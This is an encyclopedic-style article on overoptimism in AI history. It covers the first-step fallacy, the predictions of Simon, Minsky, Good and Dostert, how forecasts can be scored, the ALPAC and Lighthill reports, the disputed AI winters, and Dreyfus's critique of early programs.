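# Overoptimism in the history of AI: the first-step fallacy and the record of past predictions

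## What is the first-step fallacy?

The first-step fallacy is the mistake of treating an early, limited success as evidence that the final goal lies further along the same path. The phrase comes from the history of artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers since the 1950s have often taken a program that did one clever thing as a sign that general machine intelligence was near. Hubert Dreyfus, an American philosopher and the best-known critic of this habit, illustrated it with a remark by his brother Stuart, an engineer, that it was like claiming the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

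The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell quotes Dreyfus's definition in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021). He defines the fallacy as the belief that AI research, since its earliest programs, has been "inching along a continuum at the end of which is AI". On this view, any improvement to a program, however small, counts as progress.

Climbing a 20-metre tree brings the monkey closer to the moon by about one part in 19 million of the distance. Dreyfus had already used the image, with a man instead of a monkey, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper the RAND Corporation published in 1965. He was answering Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman, the editors of an early anthology of AI research, who had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". By that definition, climbing the tree counts as progress. So does a program that answered questions about baseball in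 a tiny vocabulary and a simplified grammar, which the anthology presented as an "important initial step" towards explaining how people comprehend language.

Others have independently used the same image. *The Mountaineer's Fallacy*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a climber on Everest who improves a key measure, distance from the moon, but wastes a great deal of effort. The post also warns of the opposite error of working directly on the real problem and making no progress, when work on related problems might have revealed its key parts.

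### Where the phrase comes from

Dreyfus credited the term to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an Israeli logician who worked on machine translation in the 1950s. The evidence for this attribution is Dreyfus's word and Forbes' *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (2023), a retelling of Bar-Hillel's career, rather than a dated text by Bar-Hillel. According to Forbes, Bar-Hillel wrote and spoke about "the fallacy of the first step". He reasoned that a computer usually has much further to go from doing something badly to doing it correctly than from not doing it at all to doing it badly. People commit the fallacy when they see a computer do badly what it previously could not do at all, and assume that the rest only takes patience and further engineering.

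In October 1967 Bar-Hillel illustrated the fallacy to the American Society for Cybernetics with an example from chess. A computer that plays its first six or seven moves well has not shown that it can play the rest of the game. The day before, Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had told the same audience that a chess program by Richard Greenblatt played like a talented person with at least two years' experience. Bar-Hillel conceded in his talk that he seemed to be wrong. Later he went to MIT and played the program himself. It answered within a second or so, always by the book, until his tenth move, when he deliberately played something no expert would have recommended. The program ran for about a minute and a half and then blundered so badly that he could see he would win.

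One game is weak evidence, and chess later became an awkward example for him because programs went on to master the whole game. Mitchell lists chess among the things that have proved relatively easy for machines. That later success does not justify the inference, though. A program can copy its opening moves from a book, so seven good ones were poor evidence in 1967.

Bar-Hillel had learned the lesson in his own field. *The Future of Machine Translation*, his 1962 essay, describes early progress and then a stall, without naming the fallacy. By 1952 researchers were simulating by hand a program that did little more than look up each Russian word in a dictionary, and a specialist reader could usually make sense of the English output, given time and effort. Researchers then solved thousands of smaller problems, but not ambiguity. A physicist who reads "slow neutrons and protons" generally knows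 from physics whether the protons are slow too, but a program that has only the grammar must guess. Bar-Hillel concluded that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human translator's work, and that the hopes he and others had held ten years earlier were largely unrealisable.

That forecast still seemed credible more than thirty years later, when a researcher titled a paper *The Future of MT is Now and Bar-Hillel was (almost entirely) Right* (1996). But by 2021, Mitchell also counted translation among the easier tasks for machines, thanks to systems that learn from data. Bar-Hillel had dismissed talk of learning machines for translation as premature at best, and in 1962 it was premature. He was right that the early success proved little, but he was too confident in the conclusion he drew from the obstacle.

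By 1982 the phrase had appeared in the business magazine *Fortune*, where it meant the belief that a simple program that works already puts researchers on the way to "a practical, intelligent machine". Muehlhauser (2016) found the article while tracing old AI forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. Dreyfus kept returning to the idea, and by 2012 he described the whole history of the field as a series of such mistakes. Mitchell then applied it to newer systems. Commentators had hailed the chess computer Deep Blue as the first step of an AI revolution. IBM called its question-answering system Watson "a first step into cognitive systems". GPT-3, a text generator from the company OpenAI, was described as a "step toward general intelligence".

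### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the fallacy may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

The mildest version of the claim is that success on a narrow task need not carry over to general ability. Playing excellent chess does not enable a program to read a letter or plan a journey. Anyone can check this by giving the same system other tasks. The results show how broad the system's abilities are today, but they don't show how long a broader system would take to build.

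A different claim is that there is an obstacle ahead that nobody has met yet. *Fortune* named one that had stopped earlier projects, the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities a program must search grows very fast as the problem gets larger. In chess, with roughly 30 legal moves in a position, looking four moves ahead (two for each side) means about 810,000 sequences, and looking eight moves ahead means over 650 billion. Success on a small problem therefore doesn't reveal how hard a larger one will be. Bar-Hillel's neutrons illustrate another obstacle, the common-sense problem, which is the difficulty of giving a machine the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. Dreyfus quotes his explanation of why early translation researchers missed it. They had solved many problems, but those were the simplest, and the few that remained were very hard. A forecaster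 who accepts this claim should move the expected date back and widen the range around it, but doesn't need to change the goal.

The most radical claim is that no continuous path leads from early successes to the goal. Dreyfus asked in 1965 whether AI resembled the approach to the speed of light, where each gain takes more effort than the last, or whether it faced a break, like a man climbing a tree to reach the moon. If there is a break, past progress doesn't help predict when AI will reach its goal, though other methods may still get there. Alchemists had early success with quicksilver, but Dreyfus pointed out that people made gold from lead only after they had given up alchemy and reached the level of the atomic nucleus.

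People working on a stalled project can't easily tell whether they face a hard obstacle or have no path to their goal. The Harvard computer scientist Anthony Oettinger described this problem in his preface to Dreyfus's *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He wrote that Dreyfus took the agonisingly slow progress of AI as a sign of "impenetrable barriers", where others would see a normal part of overcoming enormous difficulties. Oettinger thought that new evidence from AI, psychology or neurophysiology might some day settle the matter. Feigenbaum and Feldman had leaned towards the second view because nobody had ever demonstrated an insurmountable hurdle. That was a fair reply to anyone who called AI impossible, but it was not evidence that their programs were making progress towards it.

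### Rules, networks and winters

Dreyfus and Bar-Hillel were writing when the field was dominated by symbolic AI, which consists of programs that reason by applying explicit rules to symbols. Given the facts that Ann is Ben's mother and Ben is Carla's father, and a rule about grandparents, such a program will derive that Ann is Carla's grandmother. Dreyfus and Dreyfus trace the approach to Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who had concluded at RAND by 1955 that the strings of bits in a computer could stand for anything, including features of the real world. According to Mitchell, symbolic AI dominated until the 1990s and 2000s, when it was overtaken by machine learning, which builds predictive models from data.

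A neural network, by contrast, is a system of simple connected units that learns the strengths of its connections from data. Engineers can train one to tell a handwritten 3 from an 8 without writing a rule about closed loops. They supply thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the connections until the answers are mostly right. A large language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and then usually trained further to follow instructions.

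Human-level AI means a machine that can do the full range of intellectual work a person can. A program that only translates does not qualify, however well it translates. Forecasters have often meant something else. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, whose forecasts Muehlhauser collected, wrote of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. That is a much higher standard, and a machine could meet the ordinary definition for years without meeting Good's.

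An AI winter is a period in which funding for AI and interest in it fall because the field has not met expectations. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill delivered a very negative report on the field to the British government, which then ended its support for AI research in all but two universities. Historians disagree about how widespread that winter was, and Nils Nilsson dates a boom from about 1975. AI researchers introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel discussion in 1984, near the height of a later boom, to warn about what inflated expectations could bring. A new winter began about five years later. Mitchell, who received her doctorate in 1990, recalls being advised to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

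### What makes a forecast checkable

Feigenbaum and Feldman wrote that the forecast for progress in their kind of research was "most encouraging", a claim that no event could have proved wrong. A checkable forecast needs a date, a defined event, and a resolution criterion, which is a test, set in advance, for deciding whether the forecast came true.

Whether a prediction counts as a failure can depend heavily on its criterion for success. In 1959 Bar-Hillel reported an estimate that a "reliable and versatile" print reader, a machine that turns a printed page into text a computer can use, was about five years away. Dreyfus, writing just after the five years had passed, counted the estimate as another failed prediction. He relied on Oettinger, who in 1963 expected such machines to handle only very uniform material, such as ordinary typescript, for the foreseeable future. If the estimate had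 not included the word "versatile", a machine that read only typescript might have met it.

A probability adds something further, because it allows a fair score for a forecaster who was unsure. One common measure is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

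(*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 every time. A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill because unlikely things do happen, but over many forecasts, events rated at 80% should occur about 80% of the time. Old AI forecasts can seldom be scored this way. In the earliest expert survey that Muehlhauser found, from 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists gave their views on when computers would show adult human-level intelligence, but apparently nobody asked them how confident they were.

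The verdict on a forecast can depend on the definition used, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in 2000 a researcher writes: "By the end of 2020 a computer will translate scientific articles as well as a human translator does. Probability: 80%." Suppose also that when the date arrives, tests of the best system give mixed results. Specialists can follow every article in the sample. Judges who see single sentences, without knowing which came from the machine, rate the machine and human translations equally. But 12 of the machine's 50 complete articles contain an error that would mislead a chemist in the lab, compared with 1 of 50 for the human translators.

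| Meaning of "as well as a human translator does" | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| A specialist can follow the article | True | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Judges rate single sentences equally | True | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| Complete articles mislead no more often | False | (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 |

Every row has the same machine and the same written forecast, yet the penalty under the strictest reading is sixteen times the penalty under either of the other two. In 2021 an enthusiast and a sceptic could both quote the forecast accurately and reach opposite verdicts, because the researcher never wrote down how to test whether it had come true.

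## What did the first AI researchers predict, and what had they built?

In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon wrote the proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name. They proposed that ten men spend two months at Dartmouth College the following summer trying to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. In one of the field's first forecasts, they expected a "significant advance" on at least one of these goals in that time.

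In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (2014), Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh call the Dartmouth proposal very wrong, but think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available in 1955. The organisers split the problem into parts and knew that exhaustive search was inefficient, and some of them had built working computers or programming languages. Computers were already doing mathematics that only highly skilled people could do, so people had little reason to suspect that parsing English would be harder. Armstrong and colleagues think the organisers went wrong by assuming that once they had formalised part of a concept they understood informally, the rest would follow.

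### The Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver

The most famous forecasts came from Herbert Simon and Allen Newell. With Clifford Shaw, a programmer at RAND, they had written the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in elementary logic. A computer could in principle list every valid chain of steps until one ended in the right theorem, but the combinatorial explosion makes the list far too long. The RAND report *The Logic Theory Machine* contrasts systematic procedures of this kind with heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often work but are not guaranteed to.

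One of these heuristics was to reason backwards from the goal. To prove a statement Q, the program looked for an established statement of the form "if P, then Q", and then tried to prove P. If P was an axiom, the proof was complete. If not, P became the next goal and the program repeated the step.

The Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the second chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, the work in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. Chauvet (2018) writes in *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* that the program's admirers thought its proof of theorem 2.85 was more elegant than the one in the book. The program was a real achievement, but weaker evidence about human thought than it seemed. The logician Hao Wang wrote a program without heuristics that proved all 52 theorems in less than five minutes.

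The General Problem Solver followed about two years later. It separated the method of solving a problem from the subject matter, and its method was means-ends analysis, which has four steps:

1. Compare the present situation with the goal and find a difference.
2. Choose an action that reduces that kind of difference.
3. If the action isn't possible yet, make it possible first, as a subgoal.
4. Repeat until no difference remains.

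*Allen Newell*, in This Could Be Important, describes means-ends analysis, backward reasoning and subgoals as heuristics that people use. For example, someone who wants to reach an airport sees that she is some distance away, decides to take a taxi, finds that she has no number to call, and looks one up. Because the two programs used the same heuristics, they seemed to confirm that reasoning was the essence of intelligence.

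The program handled problems in symbolic logic and trigonometry. It also solved the puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat for two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. Each bank can hold from zero to three of each group, and the boat is on one side or the other, so the puzzle has at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 arrangements, some of which the rules forbid. Chess has more possible positions than that after two moves.

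Newell knew about the gap. In December 1962 he reviewed the problems of organising the chess program, the Logic Theorist and the General Problem Solver, and admitted that most were still not fully solved. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) describes how, after the first burst of activity, he concentrated on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept these models from becoming a general theory of the mind. That work occupied him until his last book in 1990. Other researchers were less hesitant, and National Academies Press' *Allen Newell* says the General Problem Solver "set the paradigm" for AI for almost a decade.

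### Four predictions for 1967

On 14 November 1957 Simon spoke at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Simon and Newell (1958) published the talk, their joint work, as *Heuristic Problem Solving*. Operations research applies mathematics to well-structured problems such as production schedules. Simon spoke about ill-structured problems, such as drafting a sick-leave policy, where an executive searches for words, not numbers. He told his audience that computers had begun to solve these problems too.

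Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) reprints the evidence Simon gave. Besides the Logic Theorist, it included a program that had learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, one that played "a pretty fair game of checkers", and several that played chess at a rudimentary level. The ILLIAC, a computer at the University of Illinois, composed music using counterpoint in the style of Palestrina. Simon warned that successful examples were still very few. He then made four predictions for the next ten years, which the table lists with the evidence and the outcomes.

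| Prediction, due by November 1967 | Evidence in 1957 | At the deadline | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | Programs that played legal chess, one of which had beaten a beginner on a small board | False | Deep Blue beat the reigning champion in 1997 |
| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | Proofs of theorems already in print | False | An early candidate is the proof of the Robbins conjecture in 1996 |
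| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | The ILLIAC's music, which one "competent judge" found interesting | No clear verdict | No agreed date |
| Most theories in psychology will be programs, or qualitative statements about programs | The Logic Theorist as a model of how people solve problems | False | Computer models spread, but most theories did not take this form |

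The chess forecast is the easiest to judge. In 1955 Newell wrote that the mechanisms he proposed for chess were too complicated for anyone to predict whether they would work. A year later a group at Los Alamos had a program that played poorly on a six-by-six board but beat a beginner. In 1957 a program by Alex Bernstein for the IBM 704 computer played two "passable amateur games". These results were about all the evidence for expecting a champion program by 1967.

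Newell, Shaw and Simon described their chess program in 1958, before they had fully debugged it. That year they also repeated the predictions about theorems and music, and said that fulfilling them would take only "moderate extrapolation" from existing programs. According to Dreyfus, who began his critique with the four predictions, a ten-year-old novice beat the program in 35 moves in October 1960. In a recollection included in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon*, a strong chess player says he laughed at the chess forecast because he "knew too much about chess". He was writing long afterwards and gives the wrong year for the talk, so his account is only modest evidence of what experts thought at the time.

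In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in a six-game match. Deep Blue never held the world title, but Simon clearly meant a machine that could beat the best human player. That took forty years instead of ten, and Deep Blue came from a different line of work than Simon's. IEEE Computer Society's *Herbert A. Simon* explains that Simon's chess programs imitated the highly selective search of a human player, while later and stronger ones such as Deep Thought, the forerunner of Deep Blue, relied on massive computing power to make up for their lack of chess knowledge. Progress in Simon's own programs would therefore have been a poor guide to the date, even if measured carefully.

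Many of the first AI researchers believed that great chess relied on the same principles as all intelligent behaviour, and that they could isolate those principles in chess and apply them elsewhere. Deep Blue later beat the world chess champion without supplying such principles, but Muehlhauser suggests that the belief had encouraged some of the researchers' optimism.

Some people were quick to declare success on the forecast about theorems. The psychiatrist and cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby praised a program by Herbert Gelernter for what he thought was a new proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. He believed the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed it, but Pappus of Alexandria had given the same proof around the year 300. Gelernter wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory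 three years later, but they were not. In 1996 EQP, a program by William McCune of Argonne National Laboratory, settled the Robbins conjecture, a question in algebra open since the 1930s. Whether that theorem is "important" is a matter of taste, and the forecast didn't include a test for importance.

The other two predictions are even vaguer. Simon didn't say how many critics would have to accept the music, or which ones. "Qualitative statements" about programs could cover almost any theory that describes the mind as processing information. Such theories did become common in psychology, but nobody could have shown in 1967 that most theories in the field took that form.

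Simon also predicted, without giving a date, that in a "visible future" machines would handle the same range of problems as the human mind. Within a year the mathematician Richard Bellman objected in print that it was irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words.

### "Any work that a man can do"

In 1960 Simon wrote, in his most quoted sentence, that machines would be capable, within twenty years, "of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he predicted that people would keep a comparative advantage in handling rough and irregular surroundings, in some unprogrammed problem-solving, and in services in which people meet face to face. People often quote the sentence alone, as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980 and of an economy with no need for workers, but the second part is a misreading.

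According to the economic principle of comparative advantage, it can make sense to give people some of the work even when machines are better at all of it. Suppose that in an hour a machine can process 20 invoices or dig 2 holes, and a person can process 5 invoices or dig 1 hole. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to dig a hole, the machine could process 10 invoices and the person only 5, so the person should do the digging. *What have computers to do with management?* (1959), a short RAND paper, makes the related point that once programmers have solved the technical problems, the choice between man and computer depends less on what is feasible and more on the economic and other consequences.

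Muehlhauser concludes from the context that it is not so clear that Simon meant human-level AI, but that seems too generous. Simon separated what machines could do "technologically" from what they would do "economically", and made no exceptions to the first. In another passage from 1960, quoted by the historian Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM's *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, Simon expected machines to be technically capable of replacing "any and all human functions in organizations" in much less than 25 years. He also expected that within a decade they would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information. Neither had happened by 1985.

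Simon's economic forecast did better. *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work* (Langlois, 2002) argues that his 1960 essay holds up remarkably well as a picture of how people and machines came to divide the work. Simon made the forecast by asking which tasks suited people and which suited machines, given how differently they process information. That approach doesn't depend on machines matching the full range of human abilities by a particular year.

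Optimism was common across computing. Haigh points out that predictions from the same years about graphics, databases and communication by computer were also overly optimistic, but that the results eventually surpassed them.

### The dates of Good and Minsky

In 1962 I. J. Good, the mathematician who imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", argued from evolution because he had no program to extrapolate from. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only the last million were in human form, so he reasoned that most of the difficulty should lie in building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a baby would cost many times more, and from a baby to a "baby Newton" only a little extra. He put the cost at about $500 million, give or take a factor of ten. Muehlhauser traced four of Good's forecasts to their sources.

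| Written in | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | A "really useful artificial brain", if anyone builds one within 100 years | 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½: about 1972 to 1989 |
| 1962 | Machines that start an explosive development in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More probable than not before the end of the twentieth century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years: 1984 to 2004 |

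The predicted events differ, so the rows do not form a single series. Still, in 1962 Good thought the decisive moment was 16 years away, and by 1970 he thought it was 24 years away. The last date in the table passed without an ultraintelligent machine. To his credit, Good gave ranges and odds, and he said the 1962 date was only a guess.

Marvin Minsky was more cautious in 1961 than his reputation suggests. He said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 at the time and died in 2016, before this had happened. The word "may" makes the statement hard to call false, but it was still optimistic. In 1967 he was firmer. He wrote that within a generation few compartments of intellect would remain outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". As evidence he cited machines that played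 games, learned to play them, worked on abstract mathematics and dealt with expressions in ordinary language. If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the prediction should have come true by 1997 at the latest. By then a machine had beaten the world chess champion, but machines still could not handle most compartments of intellect.

A third statement attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In November 1970, *Life* magazine published an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach quoted Minsky as saying that "in from three to eight years" there would be a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being, able to read Shakespeare and grease a car. Minsky denied saying it and wrote a long rebuttal. In an interview published in 1997, he called the quotation "made up".

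There are other reasons to doubt the article. Darrach misspelled Shakey's name throughout and called Alan Turing "Ronald". He claimed that the robot, with the right equipment, could roam the moon for months without instructions from Earth, but it could barely get down a straight corridor. Bertram Raphael, who worked on the project and had spent a lot of time with Darrach, said the team never demonstrated anything for Darrach because they were changing computer systems during his visit. Raphael also said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or completely out of context.

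None of this proves what Minsky believed in 1970. He later said he had shared McCarthy's view that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years, but the earliest source Muehlhauser found for Minsky saying so dates from 1981. McCarthy's own version, "five to 500 years", first appears in 1977. By then both men had seen the early hopes fail. The quotation in *Life* doesn't belong in a list of failed forecasts, and the case against the early optimists can be made without it, because Minsky published the 1967 statement under his own name.

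### Machine translation from 1954 to 1966

On 7 January 1954, Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated Russian sentences into English. The program had a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. One rule reversed the order of two words, so that the Russian for "general major" came out as "major general". The organisers had chosen the sentences beforehand. Léon Dostert, the Georgetown linguist behind the project, predicted that computer translation in important fields of several languages might be a reality in five years, perhaps three.

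The first mechanical dictionary also appeared in 1954, and over the next ten years five American government agencies spent about $16 million on translation research. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the dictionary, later blamed "over-zealous propagandists" on both sides of the Iron Curtain for the idea that fully automatic, high-quality translation was at hand.

Designers who know every sentence in advance can leave out the meanings that would cause trouble. In 1960 Bar-Hillel illustrated the problem they face when they can't, with a short story about a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." An English reader knows at once that this pen is a playpen and not something to write with. As in his slow neutrons example, the grammar doesn't settle the meaning, because "the ink was in the pen" has the same structure. The reader settles it by knowing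 roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are, and that a thing must be smaller than whatever contains it.

Bar-Hillel considered giving the machine this knowledge, but it would then need a universal encyclopedia as well as a dictionary, and he dismissed that as a fantasy. He assumed that people would have to write the knowledge down for the machine. Later machine-learning systems learned much of what they needed from large collections of text.

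In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), sponsored by the Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, reported on machine translation. It found that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect". The five-year period in Dostert's prediction had ended in 1959. According to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, the government then cancelled all its funding for machine translation research after the report.

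### Who doubted it at the time

John Pierce, an executive director of research at Bell Labs, chaired the ALPAC committee. He had already clashed with the optimists in 1961, at a panel discussion that Muehlhauser describes. Pierce opened his lecture by admitting that he was no expert on computers, then discussed what the programs of the day could not do. McCarthy answered that this picture was "almost completely false" because it was static and left out future machines.

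Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 with the right program could read printed letters faster than a person, and eventually handwriting too. He thought it possible, though he doubted it, that the 704 could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas if it only had a larger memory. A Samsung Galaxy S6, a phone from 2015, does arithmetic about 2.9 million times faster than the 704. Pierce jokingly asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live that long. Minsky had set no deadline, so he could never lose the bets.

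Claude Shannon, who had founded information theory and signed the Dartmouth proposal, spoke at the same event. He accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain. But he noted that a machine usually becomes much slower when it imitates another, and that it can only imitate what someone can describe in full detail, which nobody could do for the brain. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which no single component had a simple, describable function. That is a fair description of a neural network, but in 1963 he expected no spectacular results from that approach for a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. He thought the problem of machines smarter than people was "a long way in the future", if it ever arose.

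Frank Rosenblatt was more hopeful about neural networks. In 1957 he proposed the perceptron, a simple network that would learn to recognise visual patterns, and he expected such devices "ultimately" to form concepts, translate languages and sort military intelligence. As Chauvet recounts, Minsky and Seymour Papert published a book in 1969 showing that the simplest perceptrons could not compute some elementary functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two statements is true. Funding for neural network research then fell to almost nothing. Rosenblatt's long-term hopes look better today than they did then, but he gave no date for them.

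J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later ran the Pentagon's computing research, took a middle position in 1960. He reported an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking on their own before 1980. In the meantime, he expected people and computers to work as partners, perhaps for 15 years, though it might be 10 or 500.

These doubters help us judge the optimists because they had access to much the same facts. Muehlhauser guesses, with hindsight, that he might well have believed the hype if he had spent fewer than 15 hours on the subject and talked mostly with people like Simon and Minsky, but that after more than 40 hours he would probably have sided with Shannon and Pierce. He also notes that the vast majority of early AI publications gave no forecast, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one. The famous predictions may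 therefore reflect the views of the field's boldest members more than its average opinion.

### The Lighthill report and the disputed first winter

Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the Science Research Council commissioned Lighthill's hostile 1973 report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important British centre for AI. Lighthill approved of practical work on industrial automation and of computer models that helped scientists study the brain, but he objected to ambitious projects that claimed to unite the two in a new science of machine intelligence.

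Haigh draws on a study by the historian Jon Agar to explain why the attack succeeded. AI researchers had blurred the line between particular techniques and general intelligence. This let them turn narrow achievements into vast promises, but it also exposed them to criticism from anyone who asked how the two were connected.

Many accounts treat the report as the start of the first AI winter. In the same year, however, the US Congress, worried about military influence over universities, prohibited the Pentagon's research agency ARPA from funding work with no direct military purpose. A laboratory that lost funding in 1974 may have lost it because of this ban rather than because its forecasts had failed.

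Historians also measure different things. Russell and Norvig emphasise failures and lost funding, and date their "dose of reality" from 1966 to 1973. Haigh counted members of SIGART, the AI group within the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American society for computer scientists. SIGART's membership about doubled between 1969 and 1973, to 1,241, and reached 3,500 by mid-1978, during what should have been the coldest years of the AI winter. The association as a whole grew by less than half between 1969 and 1978. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in books during the 1970s.

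These figures show that interest was rising, but joining a society costs little and does not fund a laboratory. Haigh accepts that the few elite centres that had depended on ARPA may well have suffered. Their researchers were also the most likely to write memoirs, and so to shape how the field remembered the decade. Their memories vary, though. The computer scientist Danny Hillis found MIT's AI laboratory in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974, and the problems began to look harder only later. If a winter requires a fall in both funding and interest, the field as a whole did not have one in the 1970s. In a follow-up column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh dates the real winter to the collapse of the 1980s expert-systems boom and calls it a slump of two decades.

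## What did Dreyfus argue, and how did AI researchers answer him?

Eight years before the Lighthill report, Hubert Dreyfus asked how AI researchers got from particular techniques to general intelligence. He taught philosophy at MIT and became a consultant at the RAND Corporation through his brother Stuart, who worked with computers there. Dreyfus's paper *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew out of an informal talk he gave at RAND in August 1964. RAND printed it with a notice that the views were the author's own.

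Dreyfus asked how far anyone could program a digital computer to play games, solve simple problems, read sentences and recognise patterns, as children and sometimes animals do. Other philosophers were debating whether a robot could love or be conscious, and Dreyfus thought they were taking for granted machines that nobody had built.

### The pattern in four fields

Dreyfus found that work on game playing, problem solving and translation had begun with dramatic success and then run into unexpected difficulties. The early success came from doing easy tasks, or doing hard ones poorly, and further work brought diminishing returns. He added that the programs had fallen short of the researchers' own expectations rather than a standard set by outsiders.

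Dreyfus made his most detailed case about games. By 1955 Arthur Samuel had a checkers program that played a fairly interesting game, and an improved version later beat a former Connecticut champion. Chess was harder because a program has to discard most of the possible moves without following them up. Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program came after those from Los Alamos and IBM, and according to Dreyfus it had not improved in five years. The latest attempt, by Burton Bloom at MIT, played "a stupid game". Dreyfus concluded that the only advance in nine years seemed to be that a machine now played badly on a full board instead of a six-by-six one.

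Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves rated the play of all three main chess programs as mediocre, yet the programs' reputation had grown. In 1959 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, told a philosophy conference in New York that chess machines could answer a master's moves with the textbook replies until some point in the middle game. At the same meeting the philosopher Michael Scriven said that machines were already capable of a good game. A Russian cyberneticist called Simon's forecast that a machine would be champion within ten years "conservative".

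Translation had followed the same course, and Harvard's Computation Laboratory had dropped its work on Russian to concentrate on English syntax. Pattern recognition followed it less closely, because it never had an easy early success. Programs could transcribe hand-sent Morse code and learn to recognise hand-printed letters, but a person usually had to specify which features to use. One program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler generated its own features, but it recognised only five letters.

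This record was a good reason to distrust the next promise, but it covered only about ten years. Anyone who concluded from it that progress would stop was extrapolating from a short run of results, as the optimists had. Dreyfus partly accepted this, writing that only experiments could show how much progress faster machines and cleverer heuristics would bring. To argue for a limit, he had to explain why the programs had got stuck, and he looked for the explanation in what people do differently.

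### What people do that the programs did not

Dreyfus took his first example from a chess player who was thinking aloud. The player notices that his opponent's rook is undefended, then works out that if he pushes a pawn and the bishop retreats, he can give check with the queen and capture the rook. A program can do the second part, which Dreyfus called "counting out", but that doesn't explain how the player noticed the rook. Newell, Shaw and Simon estimated that a person considers far fewer than 100 positions before a move, so the player can't have checked everything. Dreyfus argued that cues from all over the board had made that area look promising, although the player attended to none of them separately. He called this fringe consciousness, after William James's example of a ticking clock that we notice only when it stops.

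The second ability is telling the essential from the accidental. Newell and Simon had compared the steps of the General Problem Solver with the spoken reasoning of a person working on the same logic problem. At one point both found the right rule for changing some signs. The program simply applied it, but the person saw that he should have used the rule differently earlier and went back to correct that step. Newell and Simon admitted that nothing in the program corresponded to this, and suggested giving it a little hindsight about its past actions. Dreyfus answered that a program that rechecked every past step at every stage would soon stop making progress, whereas the person had gone straight to the step that mattered.

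A later version of the program could plan by ignoring small changes, such as turning "P or Q" into "Q or P", until it had found a rough route to the solution. But Newell, Shaw and Simon had sorted the twelve permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before they wrote the program, so in Dreyfus's view they had supplied the insight themselves.

The third ability is tolerance of ambiguity. A parent who tells a child in a crowd to "stand near me" may mean "press up against me", while a scientist who says it to another at Los Alamos may mean "stand a mile away". Both listeners understand the request well enough to act on it without having a definition of "near". Dreyfus thought a digital computer had to remove all the ambiguity before it could begin.

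He added a fourth ability, "perspicuous grouping", which combines the others. For example, people can recognise an unfamiliar painting as a Cézanne by comparing it with a typical one, even if no single trait appears in all of Cézanne's paintings.

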